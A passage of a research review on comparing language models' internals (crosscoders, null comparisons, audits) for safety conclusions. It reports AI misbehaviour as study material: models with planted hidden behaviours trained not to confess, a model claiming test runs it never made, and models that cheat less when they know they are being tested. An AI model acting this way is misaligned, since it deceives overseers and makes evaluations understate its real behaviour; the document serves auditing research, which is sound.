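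Flagging by topic also limits what the search can find. A difference in how the models handle tax advice, for example, would probably go unflagged among the thousands of other latents. Kempf and colleagues propose that a claimed difference between models should predict their behaviour on new prompts. Applying this test to a sample of exclusive latents would show how many correspond to anything a user could notice, whatever their topic.

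### Lacking a direction or lacking a concept

Jiralerspong and Bricken use "exclusive" to mean that a direction in one model has no direct linear counterpart in the other. They claim that Qwen's direction for Communist Party alignment is exclusive in this sense, but not that Llama lacks the concept. Llama might represent it by combining a direction for China with one for official language, and could then still explain Beijing's position on Taiwan well.

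Even the claim about directions needs independent evidence, because the DFC forces every Qwen-exclusive latent to have a Llama direction of length zero by design. The evidence has to come from steering Llama with a translated direction, and the result depends on the quality of the translation. A probe, here a linear classifier trained on Llama's activations, would be a useful addition. If it could separate party-aligned text from critical text on the same subjects, Llama would have a linear direction for the distinction after all.

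The method also can't identify what caused a difference, and Jiralerspong and Bricken don't claim it does. Qwen's latent could come from its pretraining text, from instruction data written to follow Chinese rules, or from the larger model it was distilled from. Comparisons within a family could narrow this down. If steering along the same direction had the same effect in Qwen3-8B-Base, the later training could not be the only cause.

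Another option is to train models specifically for the comparison. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model, each with five layers and trained on the same billion tokens of papers, code and simple stories, so the training text can't explain a difference between them. But a difference could still come from the mixture-of-experts model's extra training objective or, without several runs of each model, from the random seed.

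### A partition that fills itself

In a post about the project, Anthropic compares the method to a programmer's "diff" tool, which returns nothing when two files are identical. A DFC given two identical models would still reserve about 6,550 latents for each.

In practice, the reserved latents get used. All but one of the 6,533 reported for GPT-OSS were active, as were 99.6% of DeepSeek's, 90.5% of Qwen's and 79.0% of Llama's. The term in the loss that revives inactive latents makes this more likely. The number of exclusive latents therefore depends mostly on the partition size the researcher chooses. For the same Llama and the same Qwen, it was about 1,310 per model with a 1% partition, 3,930 with 3% and 6,550 with 5%. This effect does not show up in the usual quality measures. With a tenth of its dictionary reserved for single models, the DFC explained 81.7% of the variance, the same as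 the standard crosscoder, and its latents were equally easy to describe.

*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) found the same thing in two image models, DINO and CLIP. It used a joint dictionary of 8,192 blocks (small groups of latents), with a quarter reserved for each model. Only one block went unused. The study then trained a separate dictionary on each model and looked for the blocks from those dictionaries in the joint one. About 5% of the CLIP blocks found there matched blocks reserved for DINO, which suggests that some "DINO-only" blocks describe things CLIP represents too. The joint dictionary recovered 82% of DINO's blocks but only 53% of CLIP's. The study leaves open whether CLIP's features are a subset of DINO's or just harder to recover.

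Real differences can also end up outside the exclusive partitions. In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) trained 36 DFCs and 12 standard crosscoders on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and a version of it trained by reinforcement learning to call software tools. When they replaced the base model's activations with a crosscoder's reconstructions, the share of prompts on which the base model named the right tool rose from 0% to an average of 6.8%. The base model has no access to the other model's exclusive latents, so they conclude that part of the new ability is in the shared partition.

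That conclusion needs one more control. Reconstruction also raised the trained model's own score from 19% to 50%, and half of the examples used to train the crosscoders were about tools. Reconstruction may therefore push any model towards text about tools. An SAE trained on the base model alone, with the same examples, would test this. Shportko and colleagues also found that, with 5% partitions, penalising the exclusive latents reduced the trained model's gain from 34.8 to 25.8 points, but one of the six matched pairs of runs accounts for nearly half of that drop.

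Their steering results are more encouraging. Strengthening one exclusive latent in a DFC improved tool choice by 65 points, while a standard crosscoder needed 33 latents to reach 70. These are the best results from many settings, each tested on 40 prompts, and they have not been repeated on new prompts. If they replicate, a DFC can capture much of a known difference in a single latent, even though it also produces many false differences.

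### Comparisons where nothing should differ

To find out how many exclusive latents are false, a researcher could run the whole procedure on models that don't differ in the relevant way. Several such null comparisons are possible, and each would catch different errors:

| Models compared | What differs | Errors it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| One model and a rotated copy of itself | only the coordinates | false latents from the crosscoder |
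| Two training runs of one recipe | the random seed | also ordinary variation between runs, and bad translations in the exclusivity score |
| Two models trained alike with different tokenizers | the tokenizer, and the amount of text or training | also mistakes in aligning tokens |

The rotated copy is the easiest test. The researcher records a model's activations, multiplies each one by the same random rotation, and treats the results as a second model. Since a rotation loses no information, every exclusive latent the DFC reports is false. But this test is too easy for the exclusivity score. A linear map can undo a rotation exactly, so nearly every latent would translate well and score 1. Testing the score requires two separately trained models, because a linear map is unlikely to match their activations perfectly.

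For the last row, a researcher could use the 14 models that Altıntaş and colleagues trained with different tokenizers.

No published study appears to have run any of these comparisons with a DFC. The closest result comes from Jiralerspong and Bricken, who mention that preliminary tests on base models and their fine-tuned versions produced "mirror features", similar latents that each appear exclusive to a different model. One would expect this when two models differ too little to use all the latents reserved for their differences.

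Related measurements suggest that null comparisons could show large differences. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) trained SAEs on the same activations with different random seeds. With 512 latents, 91.8% had a match in the other SAE, but with 32,768 latents only 54.5% did. Matching separately trained dictionaries of that size could therefore make nearly half of one model's latents appear to be missing from the other, even if the models were identical. Variation between training runs can also distort comparisons. In a study of behaviour, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that comparing one model from each of two training recipes reversed the ranking given by their six-model averages 23% of the time.

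Researchers in neighbouring areas already use null comparisons. For benchmark scores, *Measured or Real?* (2026) randomly reassigns the models' scores on each question, so that all the models become equally good. Its method then reported at least one false difference in 5 to 7% of the shuffled datasets, close to the intended 5%. For SAE latents, *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) creates a fake counterpart to each latent, with similar statistics but no additional information about the task. If many fakes look relevant, many of the real latents probably look relevant by chance. In one application, this method selected 129 latents, of which at most 10% were expected to be false. For diffing, a rotated copy could likewise supply latents that are known to be false.

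A diffing method should also be able to report that it found nothing. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes an AI agent that questions two models for up to ten turns, then must either report a difference it has tested or state that there was none. The agent sees only the models' answers, so it can't replace a crosscoder, but researchers could use it to check candidate differences from one.

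Computing requirements are a small obstacle to running a null comparison. Jiralerspong and Bricken needed about a day on three GPUs to collect activations for a pair of models, and another day on one GPU to train each crosscoder. They used around 500,000 queries to Claude to describe all the latents, but a null comparison could describe only a sample of them.

Suppose 60% of the sampled exclusive latents score 5 for Llama and Qwen, and 45% do for two training runs of the same recipe. Around three-quarters of the top scores between Llama and Qwen could then come from artefacts or ordinary variation between runs, and a score of 5 would by itself be weak evidence of a real difference. If only 5% of the latents scored 5 for the two runs, even the Django latent would be worth re-examining.

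## What evidence a safety conclusion needs

A difference that survives a null comparison is probably real, but it may have no bearing on safety. For example, an auditor comparing the two invented 8B models, Alder and Birch, might find that deception-related latents have an average autointerpretability score of 0.82 in Birch and 0.71 in Alder, and conclude that Birch is safer, or at least easier to monitor.

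Birch is safer if it deceives people less often. That is different from being easier to monitor, which means that a tool that reads its activations catches more of the deception that does occur. A clean latent for deception might even be a sign that a model deceives people more often. When Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial activations, most designs recovered almost nothing but the common features, so a model that often deceives people could get a cleaner deception latent than one that hardly ever does.

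### From a score to a safety claim

The auditor's argument has four steps, and each needs its own test.

| Step | Test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The difference is real | repeat the measurement with new passages and new SAE seeds, and run a null comparison | two measurements of Birch differ by as much as Birch and Alder do |
| Training caused it | train copies of one model that differ only in the training method | copies trained without the method have equally clean latents |
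| It affects behaviour | suppress and strengthen the latents while the model has a reason to deceive | random directions of the same length change the rate of deception as much |
| It holds in deployment | run the monitor on realistic conversations, with the product's own template and settings | the monitor misses deception of a kind that it caught in the laboratory |

Not every conclusion needs all four steps. A company choosing between Alder and Birch can skip the second step because it doesn't need to know why the models differ. It may not need the third step either, since a latent that is active whenever Birch deceives someone would be a useful warning sign even if it had no influence on Birch's answers. The claim that cleaner latents make Birch safer does need the third step, and the claim that a particular training method produces safer models needs both the second and the third.

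The fourth step is easy to underestimate because deception is presumably rare in ordinary use. In the next table, which uses invented figures, 100 of a million conversations are deceptive, and the company has built one monitor for each model.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive conversations that the monitor catches | 80% | 90% |
| Honest conversations that it flags by mistake | 0.1% | 1% |
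| Real cases among the alarms | 80 | 90 |
| False alarms | about 1,000 | about 10,000 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 7.4% | 0.9% |

Birch's monitor catches more deception, but a team with time to read 1,000 randomly chosen alarms would find about 74 real cases in Alder and 9 in Birch. A paper that reported only the share of deception caught would make Birch seem easier to monitor. A fair comparison would set both monitors to the same rate of false alarms.

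### A ladder of designs

The first two steps depend on which models the researcher compares. The designs below run from the most controlled to the least.

| Design | What differs | What it can support | Open models that make it affordable |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, measured twice | the random parts of the measurement | an estimate of the error in the tools | any open-weight model |
| Two seeds of one recipe | starting weights, order of the data, or both | an estimate of ordinary variation between training runs | the multi-seed versions of Pythia |
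| One factor changed | the factor, plus variation between runs | a causal claim about that factor, for that recipe and size | Pythia with and without duplicate text; TokSuite for tokenizers |
| Checkpoints along one run | all the training between the two checkpoints | a claim about when something changed | Pythia, OLMo |
| Unrelated releases | nearly everything | a description of those two models, and ideas to test | Llama, Qwen, Gemma and others |

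The first two designs give a baseline for judging differences found with the other three. If two measurements of Birch differ by 0.02, and two models trained with its recipe from different seeds differ by 0.04, then a difference of 0.05 between two training methods is very weak evidence that the methods have different effects, but the auditor's 0.11 still needs an explanation.

More training runs make smaller differences visible. A common rule of thumb for the number of runs of each kind is

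n ≈ 16 (σ / δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs of one recipe and δ is the difference the researcher hopes to detect. This gives roughly an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% threshold. With σ = 0.03 and δ = 0.05, the researcher needs about six runs with each method. For a difference of 0.025, the number rises to about 23. Training six 8B models twice over is beyond most research groups, but training a dozen small ones isn't.

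EleutherAI made Pythia for this kind of work. The original suite has models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on their data in the same order, with 154 checkpoints each. A later extension added nine more seeds for each of five sizes, the largest with 410 million parameters. OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, comes with its training data, code and intermediate checkpoints. The institute has also released checkpoints from between the stages of instruction tuning, so a researcher can compare a model before and after one stage, or repeat that stage with a new seed.

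Even these suites need checking. Tang and colleagues found that some Pythia models shared their starting weights. EleutherAI also trained each of the original sizes on text with the duplicates removed, but this changed more than one factor, because the dataset shrank and those models trained on part of it twice. A result from models with 410 million parameters also may not hold for a product many times larger. In the experiments by Heap and colleagues, for example, random networks matched trained ones much better at large sizes than at small ones.

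Comparing checkpoints is often a developer's best option because it needs no extra training runs. But like any comparison between a model and its ancestor, it can't separate the effects of the different parts of training between the two, and without a second run nobody knows whether the same change would happen again.

### Comparing what the models write

Evidence for the third and fourth steps can start with the models' answers. Kempf and colleagues tried their two methods on three pairs of models. One method uses a language model, and the other uses an SAE applied to the answers.

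| Models compared | Found by both methods | Only by the language model | Only by the SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and a copy trained on risky financial advice | harmful advice | much shorter answers; invented facts | talk of aggressive, rapid growth |
| Gemma-2-9b-it and a copy trained to assume a female user | shorter, poorer answers | invented facts | odd patterns where the text ends |
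| Two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | more tables in the newer version | none reported | more mathematical notation, stated explicitly |

Each claimed difference was scored for frequency and accuracy on 500 new prompts. Frequency is the share of prompts on which the claim applies to either answer. Accuracy is how often the claim points to the right model when it does apply. Other language models rated how interesting and how abstract the claims were. The language model and SAE methods came out about even on frequency, accuracy and interest. The language model's claims were more abstract in all three comparisons, and usually a larger share of them held up on the answers that had suggested them. For Gemini, the language model reported the use of tables to organise information, which scored 3.0 for abstraction on a scale from 1 to 5. The SAE method reported pipe and hyphen characters, which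 scored 1.33. A direct count confirmed that tables had become more common, rising from 0.7% of answers to 13.9%.

A claim about a model's behaviour can be accurate but rarely apply. The claim about harmful advice was right every time it applied, but it applied to only 17 of the 500 prompts (3.4%). A sample can miss rarer behaviour entirely. If a model does something once in every 1,000 answers on average, there is a 37% chance that a sample of 1,000 answers contains no example of it.

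The diffing agent from Google DeepMind's interpretability team can search for rare behaviour more actively because it writes its own prompts. It requests up to five answers from each model and uses them to decide what to ask next. It is instructed to assume that the models are identical until it has strong evidence that they differ. Over 50 runs per pair, it found that Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helplines to refusals about weapons, while Gemini 3 Pro did so only if the user mentioned self-harm. It also found that Gemini 3 Flash kept naming the heroes of its stories "Elias Thorne".

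The team tested the agent on differences they had planted. One copy of a model followed a hidden rule, such as replying in French if the prompt had fewer than 30 words. The agent was scored equally on finding the behaviour and finding the condition that triggered it, and it was better at finding the behaviour. The team then made the changes much subtler, such as indenting Python code with two spaces instead of four, and gave another agent access to only the altered model. The agent that could compare both models almost always did better. Two-space indentation, for instance, looks normal unless you can see that the other model uses four. This is some of the best evidence for diffing in general, though it involves no internals.

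The agent didn't detect that the altered Gemma model assumes its user is a woman, which Kempf and colleagues' methods had also missed. They found afterwards that few of their 1,000 prompts could have revealed the assumption. The agent wasn't limited to those prompts and could have asked, for example, what to wear to a wedding. Instead it reported that the altered model wrote shorter answers, used less formatting and was less likely to mention being an AI when safety was at stake. The team considers this a fault in the test model, whose training had also changed behaviors more noticeable than the intended one. That explanation is fair, but it won't reassure an auditor, because two real releases also differ in dozens of harmless ways, and a harmful difference can easily get lost among them.

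### When the answers give no sign

It makes sense to examine the Gemma model's internals, since its activations may contain an assumption about the user before that assumption affects any answer. But an auditor with access to a model's internals may still miss what is hidden there. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B with hidden behaviours. The 14 behaviours included flattering the user, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests and inventing citations about AI safety.

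To plant each behaviour, the team trained some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on documents that described a model with that behaviour. The team then trained the models not to confess, either using only good examples, in which the model kept its secret, or using KTO, which also included confessions as examples of what to avoid. Combining these methods gives four versions of each behaviour.

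An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right. On average, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time with models that had learned from documents and had only good examples of secrecy, but 22.2% of the time with models that had learned from demonstrations and then trained with KTO. So how a behaviour was trained into a model can more than double the chance of finding it, even when the architecture, tokenizer and behaviour are the same.

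How a model learned a behavior is a serious confound for any claim that one model is easier to audit than another. If Birch had learned its deception from documents and Alder from demonstrations, Birch could look more transparent for that reason alone. However, the experiment varied more than the type of training data, because the document-trained models were trained on 40,000 documents and the others on only 6,000 conversations, half of them ordinary.

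Tools that read or change the internals helped on the easiest models and did slight harm on the ones trained with KTO:

| Models | Effect of internal tools on the success rate |
|---|---|
| Documents, good examples only | from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Demonstrations, good examples only | almost none, about 34% either way |
| Documents, KTO | 3.5 points lower |
| Demonstrations, KTO | 3.8 points lower |

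The best tools did not examine the target model's internals. In one, a helper model wrote many openings of plain text, which the target model continued without its chat template. The agent succeeded 58.0% of the time with this tool, compared with 35.5% for ordinary chat. Much of that gain came from the document-trained models, which had learned their behaviour from plain text. On the hardest models, no tool added more than 2.1 points.

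Evidence that an SAE helps uncover a model's behavior should include a comparison with tools that only generate text. Some models criticized AI regulation, but only when a user asked about specific laws. In one such model, the agent found this behavior in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, because latents about regulation helped it decide what to ask. That is a large improvement over chat alone, but two of the tools that only generated text reached 15 of 16.

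The agent also made poor use of good evidence. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE showed latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable agent might do better with the same latents, so the results are weak evidence about the limits of SAEs. Sheshadri and colleagues also point out that their models were narrowly fine-tuned, which can leave traces that are unusually easy to read. A harmful tendency that emerged from ordinary training might be harder to find than any of the 56.

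### How Anthropic uses internals before a release

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the report on capabilities and risks published with the model, gives the most detailed public example of a developer comparing models' internals before a release. Anthropic believed this was the first pre-release audit of a leading model's internals. The audit compared an early post-training snapshot with the final model, so both checkpoints came from the same training run.

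The researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of one snapshot and checked that its reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on others. On tests designed to elicit misbehavior, the latents whose average activation had risen most included those for fake or suspicious content, fiction and machine-generated text. The model seemed to represent the tests as artificial more strongly than before.

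The researchers used pretraining documents and ordinary chat questions as controls. The latents hardly changed on the documents. They changed a lot on the chat questions, but the biggest increases were mostly in latents for the layout of a conversation, such as the colon after "Human:". Counting changed latents on chats would therefore have measured format again. For one set of tests, the researchers also read activations only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about being tested could not explain the increase.

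To find out whether this awareness affected behaviour, they steered the final model against 14 directions on 100 prompts that tempted it to misbehave. Ten directions came from SAE latents, and four came from pairs of contrasting sentences, such as one that calls a scenario fictional and one that calls it real. Without steering, the model wrote that it might be in a test more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved. Steering against any of the directions made such remarks rarer, and for some directions the rate of misbehaviour rose, to 8–9% at most. Steering with ten random SAE latents of the same length produced no misbehaviour.

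The random-latent control is valuable because a strong push in any direction might have made the model act strangely. On 100 prompts, a rate of 1% is a single response and is weak evidence, but eight or nine responses are hard to attribute to chance when ten random latents produced none. The researchers gave all the SAE directions the same length, but not the four directions from sentence pairs, so the random latents are a proper match only for the other ten.

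Another analysis used 1,000 responses that the early snapshot produced without steering. Among those that didn't mention a test, four of the latents predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance. Awareness of being tested therefore seems to influence the model's behaviour, but to explain only a small part of why it behaved well in one test and badly in another.

In the card, Anthropic concluded that the model's good test results might partly reflect the tests, and called for more realistic ones. This is almost the opposite of the claim about Alder and Birch, which infers safety from tidy internals. Even with steering, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved no more than the older Claude Sonnet 4, which did so about 11% of the time on the same prompts. The comparison found no latents for deception or secrecy among those that changed, but Anthropic warns that this doesn't rule deception out. For example,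 the comparison would have missed a deception latent that was equally active in both snapshots.

The card also describes a way to enlarge differences without a dictionary. It changes the scores from which the model picks its next token:

amplified score = new model's score + α × (new model's score − old model's score)

Setting α = 0 gives the new model, and setting α = 1 doubles every difference from the old model. Amplifying the differences between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 made remarks about being tested more frequent and often earlier. The method can bring out behaviour too rare to show up in a normal sample. It needs two models with the same vocabulary because it subtracts their scores token by token.

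In June 2026, Anthropic reported that the internals of Claude Sonnet 5 could largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. For its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, Anthropic used a tool that turns activations into written descriptions. In one coding session, the model wrote that one strategy had won "in my runs", although it had no way to run anything. The descriptions of its activations at that point included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session". That phrase is close to the deception signal an auditor would want from Birch.

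However, the researchers used the tool on conversations that other monitoring had already flagged, mostly from an early snapshot, and all the activations came from that snapshot. This is a sensible way to look for the motives behind bad behaviour, but it can't show how common such states are in ordinary use or whether they remain in the released model. Anthropic judged the findings consistent with earlier models and not a sign of serious misalignment. It did raise its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", but because of incidents in cybersecurity tests, not anything in the activations.

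The card for Mythos 5.2, from November 2026, compares four models on one internal score. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each test conversation, and a judge rates from 1 to 10 how far the model privately treats it as a test. A rating of 6 or more means the awareness appears to shape a specific choice. The share of conversations with such a rating was 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

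Many of the usual confounds could affect this ranking. Each model took part in its own conversations, so the text differs. If each model had its own separately trained tool for describing activations, a more accurate tool could also raise a model's score. The judge infers from the descriptions that awareness shaped a choice, and this inference is much weaker evidence than steering would provide. cheema objects that the card barely estimates how much the awareness changes the model's behavior, or in which direction.

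A simple behavioural experiment addresses part of that question. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two models a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% | −4 points |
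| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% | −27 points |

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains, and so are the 5.1 pair. The internal score and the experiment therefore compare the same two sets of weights. Both suggest that the newer model is more sensitive to being tested, but the internal score rose by only 8 points, while the effect of the line grew by 23. The two numbers measure different things and don't have to match, but nobody could have predicted the second from the first. Being told about a test also differs from noticing one, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

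These results matter for the fourth step because, if Fable 5.2 cheats less when it knows it is being tested, its rate of cheating in tests may understate its rate in use. Anthropic still rated the risk from misalignment as low, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees. The September card places the analysis of internals under the reliability of the alignment assessment, where it serves as a check on the behavioural tests. No score for the internals determines by itself whether a model is released.

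### What to report

A reader can use the same list as an author. If a paper has no null comparison, for example, its results describe what the tools reported and not yet how the models differ. An author who compares the internals of two models should report:

1. Whether the conclusion is about two checkpoints, a training method or a deployed product.
2. The exact release names of both models and their ancestors, and every known difference between them.
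3. The text, template and system message each model read, the tokens and layers used, and whether the author chose the layers before seeing the results.
4. Sparsity per token and per byte, if the tokenizers differ.
5. The number of passage draws, SAE seeds and training runs, with the spread of results across each.
6. The size of the difference that the same method finds in a null comparison.
7. The effect of steering on behaviour, next to the effect of several random directions of the same length.
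8. What a plain comparison of the models' answers found.
9. For a claim about monitoring, the rates of missed cases and false alarms on realistic conversations.
10. Which differences the method would have missed, tested if possible by planting one.
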